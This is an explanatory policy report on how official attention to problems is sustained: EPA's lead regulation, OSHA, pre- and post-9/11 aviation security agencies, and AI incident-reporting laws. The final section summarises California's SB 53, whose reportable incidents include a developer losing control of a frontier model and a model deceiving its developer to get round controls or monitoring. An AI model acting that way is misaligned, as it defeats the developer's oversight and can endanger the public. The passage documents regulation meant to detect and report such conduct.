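Lead had been added to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. According to the law professor Oren, in *When Must EPA Set Ambient Air Quality Standards?*, cars were putting about 200,000 tons of lead into the air each year by the early 1970s, more than nine-tenths of all airborne lead. Children breathed it in and swallowed it with soil and dust.

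Congress gave EPA two grounds for regulating lead in fuel: lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars would need, and it might harm health. EPA announced in January 1971 that it would act on both. Within two years it dealt with the first by requiring filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. That rule was urgent because carmakers planned to fit converters to their 1975 models.

The health rule had no such deadline. Oil and lead companies opposed it, scientists disagreed about low doses, and making petrol without lead used more crude oil. John Quarles, a senior EPA official at the time, later wrote that the agency "might easily have postponed action indefinitely". The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that specialises in lawsuits, sued over the delay, and on 29 October 1973 a court gave EPA thirty days to decide. EPA issued limits on lead in petrol when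 the thirty days ended, without the support of any other federal agency.

David Schoenbrod, a lawyer at NRDC, wanted more than limits on lead in petrol. If EPA listed lead as an air pollutant, this would trigger the rest of the steps in the Act, and states would have to control smelters as well as cars. He asked the EPA administrator, Russell Train, to list it in an exchange of letters from October 1974 to February 1975. Train refused. He doubted that an air standard was practical when lead also reached people through paint, food and water, and he denied that the law required one.

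NRDC took the question to the federal district court in New York. EPA conceded that lead harmed health and came from numerous sources, but relied on the last of three clauses in section 108, which describes the pollutants to be listed as those "for which he plans to issue air quality criteria". Train, the administrator, had no such plans, so on EPA's reading he had no duty to list lead. NRDC replied that this made the word "shall" meaningless, because an administrator could escape every deadline in the Act by not planning to issue criteria.

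On 1 March 1976 the court ordered EPA to list lead within thirty days. EPA did so on 31 March, but reserved the right to withdraw the listing if it won on appeal. The Second Circuit ruled against EPA, holding that the clause about plans applied only to the first list, due in early 1971. The judges noted that Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the bill through the Senate, had told colleagues to expect criteria for lead within 13 months of the Act. They wrote that Congress meant "to eliminate, not perpetuate, opportunity for administrative foot-dragging".

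The statutory deadlines then took effect, and EPA missed them. Its scientific document was due by the end of March 1977 but appeared on 14 December 1977, after three drafts and three public meetings of a scientific advisory panel. EPA proposed a standard of 1.5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air the same day. The final standard was due 90 days later, but EPA did not issue it until 5 October 1978.

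EPA's *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (1978) records 95 written and oral comments on the proposed standard and the rules for state plans. All 25 comments that called the standard too strict came from affected industries, and 20 of those recommended 5.0 micrograms instead. Four comments favored a tighter standard, and 17 supported EPA's figure.

EPA derived the figure from the blood of children aged one to five, in whom it wanted lead to stay below 30 micrograms per decilitre. Children vary, so the agency aimed to keep 99.5 per cent of them under that level. Blood-lead levels in a population follow a bell curve once converted to logarithms, and EPA took 1.3 as the measure of spread, known as the geometric standard deviation. On such a curve, 99.5 per cent of values lie below a point about 2.58 standard deviations above the middle, so the average child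 could have at most

30 ÷ 1.3^2.58 ≈ 15 micrograms per decilitre.

EPA estimated that 12 of the 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood came from food, paint and other sources, which left 3 for lead from the air. It assumed that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added 2 micrograms per decilitre of blood, so 3 micrograms in the blood corresponded to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air.

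Each input was open to argument. The studies supported a spread of up to 1.5, which would lower the permitted average to about 10.5, less than the 12 children were already getting from other sources. The National Research Council pointed out in 1980 that no amount of lead in the air would then have been acceptable. The Council also thought the estimate of 12 could be wrong by 3 in either direction, which alone would move the standard anywhere between zero and 3.0. Oren suspects that EPA first decided what industry could bear and then chose inputs to match. The agency's own analysis estimated that a standard of 1.5 would cost $200 million more than a standard of 2.0.

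The lead industry sued and lost in 1980. NRDC disliked parts of the method but didn't sue because it preferred this standard to none. States had until July 1979 to submit plans and until October 1982 to meet the standard. Many had little interest in extensive paperwork that would probably show no need for new controls, and EPA's air staff were too busy to press them. Implementation lagged until NRDC threatened to go to court again. EPA proposed approving New Jersey's plan in December 1983 but didn't give final approval until November 1986.

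By 2005 lead emissions to the air had fallen 99 per cent from their 1970 level, mostly because of the limits on lead in petrol. EPA had predicted in 1978 that those limits would bring city air within the standard without further controls. The standard mattered mainly around lead smelters. Some of these closed, but Oren finds it hard to separate the effect of regulation from that of poor business conditions. After 1978 EPA left the standard unchanged for thirty years, although the Act called for periodic reviews, and then cut it by nine-tenths, to 0.15. It added no other pollutant to the list between 1976 and 2012, when Oren was writing.

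The suit still succeeded in sustaining official attention. It made an unwilling agency work on lead for more than two years, even though most people no longer listed pollution as a national problem. It was much less successful at reducing lead.

### The cuts of 1981 to 1983

In May 1981, Ronald Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch, a Colorado legislator and critic of the EPA, to run the agency. According to Marketplace (2017), she oversaw a one-quarter cut to its budget, and the number of enforcement cases fell sharply.

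Accounts of the size of the cuts differ. Mother Jones (2018) reports that she had eliminated 3,200 jobs by September 1981. EPA's own figures show a smaller fall, from 13,078 staff in 1980 to 12,667 in 1981 and a low of 10,832 in 1983, a loss of 17 per cent over three years. The larger number may therefore include planned cuts. Contemporaries also disagreed about the baseline. In a debate in Resources, one speaker complained that Reagan's request for EPA was a third below President Carter's last one, and another replied that a departing president's request is always inflated.

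The figures from Thomasian and colleagues avoid that problem because they compare the administration's request for 1984 with what EPA committed in 1981. Funding for the four main programmes, covering air, water, hazardous waste and toxic chemicals, would have been 44 per cent lower after inflation, and permanent staff 29 per cent lower. Enforcement staff would have fallen from 1,513 to 990. Part of the water programme's reduction came about because EPA was close to finishing the standards that the law required. But the administration also proposed cutting grants to the states while expecting them to do more, and few states had said in a survey that they could replace the money.

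The limits on lead in petrol were an early target. Small refineries faced a 1982 deadline to meet them, and one, Thriftway in New Mexico, asked Gorsuch for relief. By one participant's account, which Oren repeats, she told its lawyer that she couldn't advise anyone to break the law but added "I hope he got the message". She did not dispute the facts of the meeting but denied any wrongdoing. In February 1982 EPA proposed new rules and invited comment on abolishing the limits. Legislators, doctors, newspapers and the agency's professional staff objected, and in October EPA issued a tighter rule instead.

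Congress resisted the budget cuts too. EPA asked for a 12 per cent cut in its operating budget for 1983. *Potential impacts of reducing the Environmental Protection Agency's budget*, by Congress's auditors, records that Congress passed a 4 per cent cut in September 1982. In December the House cited Gorsuch for contempt because she had withheld documents about the cleanup of toxic waste sites. The following February, Gorsuch and Jonathan Lash, an NRDC lawyer, testified on the same day at the Senate environment committee's annual review of EPA's budget, and Lash criticised the agency's performance under her. Gorsuch resigned on 9 March 1983. Environmental Law Reporter (1984) credits congressional oversight hearings with the change of leadership.

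William Ruckelshaus, EPA's first administrator, returned to run it. Staff numbers began to rise in 1984, passing their 1981 level in 1986 and their 1980 level in 1987. His staff produced a study showing that the benefits of removing lead from petrol far outweighed the costs. The White House budget office, which had been hostile to the limits, endorsed it, and in March 1985 EPA issued a rule that removed most of the remaining lead.

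The recovery took about four years and needed a Congress willing to fight the administration. It does not guarantee that later cuts will be reversed. EPA went from 16,155 staff in January 2025 to 12,198 that September, a loss of about a quarter, according to the *Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026) from Environmental Protection Network, an advocacy group opposed to the current reductions.

### What OSHA left undone

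OSHA had a firmer legal basis than EPA and covered most private workplaces, but it fell behind quickly. Congress gave it two years to adopt existing industry and federal standards without the usual hearings. In 1971 it used this power to adopt several hundred limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, most of them from a professional association's 1968 list. It also adopted many trivial rules on equipment and furniture, which brought it years of ridicule, and in 1978 it withdrew more than 900 of them.

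The chemical limits OSHA adopted in 1971 were meant as a starting point. Replacing one required a full rulemaking, and OSHA completed only about ten on health hazards in the 1970s. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down its new limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the agency had not first shown a significant risk at the existing level. In 1989 OSHA tried to update several hundred limits in one rule, but an appeals court threw it out in 1992, holding that the agency had to justify each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits were still in force decades later.

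OSHA can be compared directly with EPA on lead, because both set limits for lead in air in 1978. EPA announced its standard for outdoor air in September, and OSHA issued its workplace limit in November, at 50 micrograms per cubic metre averaged over a working day. OSHA did not tighten its limit in the decades in which EPA cut its own by nine-tenths. Unions and health groups did take OSHA to court over delays, but OSHA's Act has no timetable for reviewing old limits and no citizen-suit section like the one in the Clean Air Act, so they had less legal basis for forcing it to act.

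The two agencies also differed in ways unrelated to deadlines and citizen suits. OSHA's rules applied inside the buildings of identifiable employers and cost them money, and air pollution affects far more voters than any one industrial chemical does. The comparison is therefore some evidence that deadlines and citizen suits made the difference, but it can't show that they did.

### How much credit the agencies deserve

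Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a buried chemical dump, became a national scandal in August 1978, when the authorities began moving families out. The scandal explains much of what later happened at EPA, though not the agency's earlier growth, since its staff had already doubled by then. Congress created the Superfund, a programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, in December 1980, and public anger about such sites was still strong when Gorsuch arrived. The withheld documents that led to her contempt citation were Superfund files. During her term, dioxin contamination came to light at Times Beach, Missouri, and the administration's 1984 budget request asked for over 40 per cent more for the Superfund and 19 per cent less for the four older programmes.

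Hilgartner and Bosk would predict this pattern, in which new money goes to the newest disaster and older problems lose funding. Without Love Canal, the cuts might have provoked a weaker reaction and lasted longer. However, polls from the 1970s suggest that the disaster strengthened a concern that had never gone away.

Environmental groups have a strong claim to credit for the work on lead and water. NRDC forced the 1973 limits on lead in petrol and the 1976 listing, and it had to threaten EPA again before the states produced their plans. But a history based on court cases will exaggerate the role of those who sue, and EPA issued the rule on unleaded petrol without being sued.

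The courts' contribution also depended on a generous reading of the law. Oren considers the lead ruling doubtful because the three conditions in section 108 are joined by "and", so EPA's plans should count as much as the other two. He suggests the ruling would probably not have survived the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A similar suit would have been harder to win from then until the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024.

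Judges ordered EPA to set a standard, but neither courts nor campaign groups could work out what it should be. EPA's scientists and economists did that. Some of them also helped to stop the 1982 attempt to weaken the petrol limits, and others wrote the study that persuaded the budget office. EPA could not have recovered so quickly if Gorsuch had emptied it completely.

The agency's existence also had a drawback. Before 1973, New York and several other cities had passed bans on lead in petrol, but EPA's weaker national limits overrode them under the Clean Air Act. Officials in those cities lost the power to act, and the pace of lead reduction depended on EPA for the next twelve years.

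## The agencies founded after 11 September 2001

The agencies founded in 1970 dealt with pollution and workplace accidents, which were chronic problems not tied to a single date. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, in which hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, are more like an AI incident because one event put the subject on official agendas all at once. They can also be compared with a surge of attention to airport security only five years earlier. At that time a federal regulator was already responsible for airport security and had a new law and a list of agreed improvements, but it left most of the improvements unfinished.

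### The recommendations after TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York shortly after take-off, killing all 230 people on board. The crash became the year's top press story, although Brookings (2016) points out that plane crashes get far more coverage than their death toll would suggest. Many people suspected a bomb. Eight days later President Bill Clinton set up a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. It made 20 security recommendations in September and 11 more the following February. In October 1996 Congress made some of the same measures law and provided $144.2 million for screening equipment and related work.

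In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A 1990 US law told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop machines that could find explosives in luggage, and the FAA certified one in 1995. The law did not require airlines to use it, and according to Government Executive's *It Takes a Tragedy* (2003), no US airline bought one. In *Aviation Security*, Fultz (1998), testifying for Congress's audit office, the GAO, told a House subcommittee that progress had stalled after Pan Am 103 because momentum and public attention subsided. He urged Congress to keep watch so that progress would not stall again.

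It largely did. The table compares the FAA's plans, as Fultz described them, with the situation at the time of the attacks. Information about the latter comes from GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony given nine days after the attacks, and Pasternak's *FAA, Airlines Stalled Major Security Plans* (2001), a Los Angeles Times investigation.

| Measure | FAA's plan | Position by September 2001 |
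|---|---|---|
| Explosives machines for checked bags | 54 by December 1997 | Only 21 by April 1998; in 2000 each checked fewer bags in a day than it could in an hour |
| Computer profiling of passengers | All major airlines by December 1997 | Many airlines used it voluntarily; the FAA was still writing the rule |
| Matching bags to passengers | A rule in November 1998 | Spot checks only |
| Standards for screening companies | A final rule in March 2000 | No rule in force |
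| Assessing weak points at airports | A standard method by March 1999 | The FAA was still refining its method |

The Gore Commission had also asked the transportation secretary for an annual public progress report, but the department produced only one, in 1998. Five days after the attacks, the FAA told the White House in a memo that it had "completed" 25 of the 31 recommendations. Pasternak found from the same memo that few of the measures were in place and working as planned.

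The clearest failure was the rule on screening companies. Airlines hired these companies to run checkpoints, and many of the companies paid little more than the minimum wage. Screener turnover at the 19 largest airports averaged 126 per cent a year. Congress ordered the FAA to certify the companies in 1996. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, a senator who had proposed the requirement complained that the FAA did not expect to finish until May 2001, saying "Five years is too long to wait." The FAA missed that date too. The same law required a report on who should be responsible for airport security, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (1999) records that the FAA delivered it about two years late.

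Several things contributed to the delay. Investigators concluded that fumes in a fuel tank, not terrorism, had caused the explosion that started the reform. Airlines objected to the cost. *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 210 industry lobbyists in 2000, 108 of whom had worked for the federal government. The FAA's job was also technically hard, because the machines were new and performed worse in airports than in the laboratory. Nobody outside the agency had an easy way to make it finish. The missed deadlines carried no penalty, and no group did for airport security what the Natural Resources Defense Council did for lead.

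It is unclear whether the missing measures would have stopped the hijackings. The head of the airlines' trade association said afterwards that better profiling might have kept the hijackers off the planes. But the existing profiling system picked out several of them, and the only consequence was extra attention to their checked bags. The FAA's no-fly list was a more obvious gap. It had 12 names that morning, while other government watchlists had thousands.

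The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied this sequence of disasters as a test of whether governments learn. Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, notes that the "windows of opportunity" opened by such events do not automatically lead to policy change. His *Lessons of Disaster* follows aviation security through several of these disasters. The record suggests that failed reforms can still help later ones. Congress did not need to invent much when it legislated in the autumn of 2001, because reviews had described the faults for a decade and the remedies were already on paper.

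### The new bodies

Within just over three years of the attacks, Congress created a screening agency, a cabinet department, an investigating commission and a new head of the intelligence services. The table gives their legal basis and approximate size.

| Body | Legal basis | Development | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, signed 19 November 2001 | Began in the Transportation Department; moved to Homeland Security in March 2003 | Over 50,000 staff |
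| National Commission on Terrorist Attacks (the 9/11 Commission) | Intelligence authorisation act, signed 27 November 2002 | Reported in July 2004; closed on 21 August 2004 | Ten members, about 80 staff |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Homeland Security Act, signed 25 November 2002 | Took in 22 agencies, most of them in March 2003 | Over 170,000 staff |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, signed 17 December 2004 | Opened in April 2005 | Under 2,000 staff |
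| National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) | Presidential order of August 2004, then the December act | Part of ODNI | Several hundred staff, many on loan |

DHS combined bodies as different as the Coast Guard, the customs service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Bush administration was reluctant to create it but gave way to political pressure. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and their budgets, a job the head of the CIA used to do in addition to running the CIA. The NCTC combines those agencies' intelligence on terrorist threats.

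### Deadlines, money and new plots

The 2001 act set deadlines, as the 1996 act had. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, the government had one year to put federal employees in charge of screening at all but five commercial airports. TSA recruited, trained and deployed them by 19 November 2002. It had more trouble with a second deadline, to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002, and Congress gave some airports another twelve months.

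Several differences explain why TSA met its first deadline and the FAA kept missing its own. The country was far more alarmed after 11 September than in 1996, and a one-year deadline left little time for the alarm to fade. TSA also had plenty of money. Anyone could see whether federal screeners had arrived at an airport, whereas few people notice a missing regulation. Most importantly, TSA did the screening itself, while the FAA had to write rules for airlines, hear their objections and persuade them to pay. Public bodies that supervise AI developers are mostly in the position the FAA was in then, because they need companies to report, test and change their products.

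A regular supply of money then kept the work going. The 2001 act added a security fee to airline tickets, and every year the appropriations committees hold hearings on the DHS budget and write a bill for it. This gives officials a reason to prepare testimony even in a year without an attack, and gives critics a regular chance to object. Before TSA was a year old, the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee called it a monster, and Reason's *Dominate. Intimidate. Control* quotes the House Appropriations Committee on its apparent inability to make "crisp decisions". Congress later capped the number of full-time screeners at 45,000. Since 2013 it has also sent part of the ticket fee to the Treasury to reduce the deficit, so even dedicated funding can be diverted. TSA still has well over 50,000 staff.

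New plots also helped sustain attention. A passenger tried to light explosives in his shoe in December 2001, British police broke up a plot to use liquid explosives in August 2006, and another passenger hid a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit in December 2009. Each led to a new procedure. From 2006, TSA required every passenger to remove their shoes, and it kept the general rule until July 2025, when few travellers can have remembered the man who prompted it. Without such plots, Congress might have cut the agency back further. But the FAA had learned in 1995 of a plot to blow up 12 American airliners, and that led to no comparable effort.

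### The commissioners' campaign

The 9/11 Commission was temporary. It was created largely because relatives of the dead lobbied for an inquiry, which the White House at first opposed. Congress gave it the power to issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents), a power that the Cyber Safety Review Board, which DHS set up in 2022, did not have. The commission published its report, with 41 recommendations, in July 2004. The intelligence act followed within five months, during an election season and while the families were still lobbying.

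After the 9/11 Commission reported, its ten members, five Republicans and five Democrats, carried on as a private body, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, under their chairman, Thomas Kean, and vice chairman, Lee Hamilton. Most federal commissions disband at that point. Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) describes a tiny staff in a Washington office trying to get the 41 recommendations implemented. The members testified, held public sessions on unfinished business and, on 5 December 2005, graded the government in the project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005).

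| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A− | 1 | Action against terrorist financing |
| B+ to B− | 12 | Director of National Intelligence; NCTC; homeland security committees in Congress; biometric border checks |
| C+ to C− | 9 | The FBI's national security workforce; transport security strategy; explosives checks at airport checkpoints |
| D | 12 | Information sharing across government; screening of checked bags and cargo; congressional oversight of intelligence; civil liberties board |
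| F | 5 | Radio spectrum for emergency services; grants based on risk; checking passengers against watchlists; publishing the total intelligence budget; shared standards for detaining terrorists |
| Incomplete | 2 | CIA reform; strategy on terrorist travel |

The new organisations received better grades than the work they were created to do. ODNI and the NCTC each received a B, but government-wide information sharing, a main reason for creating them, received a D. The four recommendations on transport security received a C−, an F, a C and a D, four years after Congress had founded an agency of more than 50,000 people to handle it. The civil liberties board received a D because, a year after Congress created it, the Senate had not confirmed its leaders, and it had no staff or office and had held no meetings.

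The grades are opinions, and the graders were judging how closely the government had followed their own advice. But they gave a reason for each grade, and they said two of the Fs would rise if Congress passed provisions it was already considering, spectrum to a C and risk-based grants to an A. A journalist could understand the report-card format at a glance. EHS Today quoted Jamie Gorelick, a former commissioner, as saying, "No parent would be happy with this report card." Falkenrath (2005), in *9/11 Commission*, commented on it the next day.

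The project shut down on 31 December 2005, according to Indiana University's *A Guide to the Papers in the Modern Political Papers Collections*, but its list stayed in use. After Democrats won Congress in 2006, they made the unfinished recommendations their first bill in the House, and President Bush signed a version of it in August 2007. The act tied more of the grant money to risk and required the government to disclose the total intelligence budget, which it reported that October as $43.5 billion. The project's report card had given both subjects an F. The election probably mattered more than the report card, since voters were angry about the war in Iraq, but the winners had a ready-made programme with a bipartisan label.

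Some items took much longer. In the 1990s, the Gore Commission had asked the FBI and CIA to supply terrorist watchlists for screening passengers. The 2005 report gave this item an F because no system using the full list was running yet. TSA finished taking over watchlist checks from the airlines in November 2010. The civil liberties board did not have enough confirmed members to work as an independent agency until 2012.

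### Polls on terrorism

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In October 2001, 46 per cent said terrorism. By the end of the decade only a few per cent did, and most named the economy or jobs. Over the same years the Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration kept most of their staff and funding.

Public concern declined more slowly when measured by a more specific question. In October 2001, 59 per cent of Americans told Gallup they were very or somewhat worried that they or a family member would become a victim of terrorism, and ten years later 36 per cent still were. Concern about pollution had followed a similar pattern in the 1970s. A politician who proposed to shrink airport security in 2010 would have faced voters who seldom thought about terrorism but could be frightened again by a single attack. Official attention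 therefore lasted partly because officials expected the public's attention to return and knew whom the public would blame.

TSA is more visible than most agencies. Its checkpoints give air travellers the kind of reminder that Downs's fading problems lack. The ritual can also reassure passengers whether or not it works, an effect Edelman would have recognised. In 2015 ABC News reported that government investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 secret tests. Such tests are designed to exploit weak points, so they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They do suggest that an agency can keep its staff and its place on the agenda for over a decade while doing its central task poorly.

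### How agencies divided their attention

*Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) examines how government agencies respond when a shock disrupts their agendas. In ordinary times leaders delegate, and each office watches its own problem and passes on what it learns, so a department can attend to many problems at once. After a shock, leaders tend to centralise decisions and tell every office to serve the new priority. This shifts attention quickly, but news about other problems must then pass through a few senior people who are busy with that priority, and specialists further down lose the standing to raise those problems.

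The 2001 attacks affected many policy areas at once, including transport, borders, public health and emergency planning. *Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009) separates whether such a disruption gains the attention of elected officials from how it affects policymaking. The distinction matters because the attacks drew abundant attention but did not lead to a coherent policy.

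Peter May, Ashley Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne studied the second problem in 2011 and called homeland security an "anemic" policy regime. In *Policy Regime Perspectives*, May and Jochim (2012) define a policy regime as the set of arrangements through which a government deals with a problem. A regime is strong when the people involved share an idea of what they are trying to do, institutions direct them towards it, and organised interests support it.

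Homeland security was weak on all three counts. Agencies did not agree on what it meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Homeland Security* found that the government still had no single definition ten years after the attacks, and that different strategy documents gave the agencies different missions. The department lacked control over much of the field because the FBI and the CIA stayed outside it. *The Disaster after 9/11* argues that combining 22 agencies produced an understaffed and underfunded organisation that displaced their earlier missions and did not connect the intelligence agencies. Contractors and local governments wanted the grants, but few groups had a stake in the policy as a whole, whereas environmental organisations defended EPA when Gorsuch cut it.

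Congress made the weakness worse. The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over DHS and recommended a single point of oversight in each chamber. Its former members gave the homeland security committees a B in 2005 but complained that the secretary and his team "still report to too many bosses". Each committee had an interest in keeping its jurisdiction, which brings hearings, money and influence. In principle this arrangement guarantees a lot of official attention, but it can lead to dozens of hearings on small parts of the department, conflicting instructions, and no committee responsible for checking whether the department works as a whole.

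### Hurricane Katrina

FEMA was one of the 22 agencies. It had built its reputation in the 1990s under James Lee Witt, who moved it away from civil defence and towards helping towns limit the damage from future floods and storms. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that little about the emergency response on 11 September suggested a need to reorganise FEMA. New York and the Pentagon had coped reasonably well, and the failures had been in intelligence and immigration control. Congress moved FEMA into DHS anyway and gave its preparedness work to another part of the department.

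Federal planners then put terrorism first. The federal government wrote a National Response Plan for all emergencies and expected states and cities to follow it, though states and cities do most of the work in a disaster and have most of the experience. Grants paid for specialised equipment for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Because politicians wanted every state to get a share, some small cities had plenty of this money while New York and Washington had too little.

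Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, when the plan was only months old. The levees protecting New Orleans failed, more than a thousand people died, and federal help came slowly to people stranded in the city. Unlike a terrorist attack, the storm had been forecast days in advance, and engineers had warned about the city's defences for years.

Birkland attributes only part of this to the attacks and dates FEMA's decline from before September 2001. By then the administration had already dropped Project Impact, Witt's main programme for preventing damage. The mayor of New Orleans also failed to carry out the city's emergency plan, and Katrina might have overwhelmed even the FEMA of the 1990s, as the White House's review maintained. The argument that attention shifted away from natural disasters is therefore stronger for the years of preparation than for the week of the storm.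 The reorganisation accelerated FEMA's existing decline and made it harder for people who knew about floods to be heard.

Katrina then set off its own surge of attention. Congress returned preparedness to FEMA in 2006 but left the agency inside DHS. Birkland reports that DHS at first rewrote its response plan with almost no input from the state and local managers who had used the old one. By late 2008 he thought the opportunity for major change had passed, as the economic crisis and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took over the national agenda.

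### Spending and risk

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argued in 2011 that the United States was spending far more on homeland security than the danger justified. They estimated that annual spending had risen by about $75 billion since 2001. Their test was to ask how many attacks the extra money would have to prevent to pay for itself:

attacks per year needed = extra cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk that the spending removes)

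They calculated that the spending would have to prevent 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, or more than four a day, if the attacks were car bombs like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in May 2010. They described their assumptions as biased in favour of the spending. They also estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million, well below the level at which regulators usually act.

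The result depends heavily on the kind of attack. If another 11 September would cost $200 billion and the spending would certainly stop it, the extra money would pay for itself by preventing one such attack every two or three years. Defenders of the spending can also point to a nuclear bomb in a city, where the loss would be so large that preventing one in several decades might be enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a nuclear attack is. Mueller and Stewart replied that most plots uncovered since 2001 had involved amateurs with little ability, and that officials who plan around the worst imaginable case can justify any budget.

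Their critics also object that the spending may be the reason there have been few attacks. This is hard to test, since plots that nobody attempted leave no record. Another objection is that fear itself does harm. In the months after the attacks many Americans drove instead of flying, and researchers have estimated that well over a thousand more people died on the roads as a result. If visible screening brought some of them back to the airports, it saved lives even if it caught no terrorists. Mueller and Stewart used the same facts against TSA, because long checkpoint queues also push people on short trips into their cars.

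Their analysis is more useful for comparing measures than for judging the whole budget. In a 2008 study of aviation, they found that strengthened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while air marshals, the armed officers who travel on selected flights, cost about $180 million per life saved. Both measures came out of the same surge of attention, but Congress paid for the doors once and has funded the marshals every year since.

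## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

In the 1990s the FAA knew what was wrong with airport security but could not get the airlines to fix it. Bodies that supervise AI developers may never learn what went wrong unless the developer tells them, because much of it happens on the developer's own computers. A few governments have therefore made reporting compulsory. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted four that had done so for general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since done the same.

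Under the European and American laws, the developer is the first to decide whether an event fits a legal definition of a reportable incident. Most of these definitions cover only events that have already caused serious harm.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, both based on the same definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote it from Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

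- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption";
- (c) someone infringes obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures. The article does not set a deadline in days.

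The numbers come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary, and a provider can show that it complies with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. A signatory's deadline for its first report depends on the harm:

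| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the duty to report begins when the company reasonably suspects, even without proof, that its model caused the harm. The report must include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective measures and an analysis of the root cause. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report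 within 60 days after that. An incident that took six months to resolve would therefore produce about six updates as well as the first and last reports, over a longer period than most news stories last.

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

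Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps select job applicants or serves as a safety component in a machine. The provider must report to the national authority in the country where the incident happened, within 2 days for critical infrastructure incidents, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. It can send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on this article does not cover reports to the AI Office under Article 55.

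Article 73 has had little practical effect so far. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

When both duties apply, the same failure could lead to one report in Brussels and another in Berlin. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that no body has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports. It also finds that the definition leaves out many harms that an ordinary reader would call serious.

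### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

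All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the final version of the bill and listed four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
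3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

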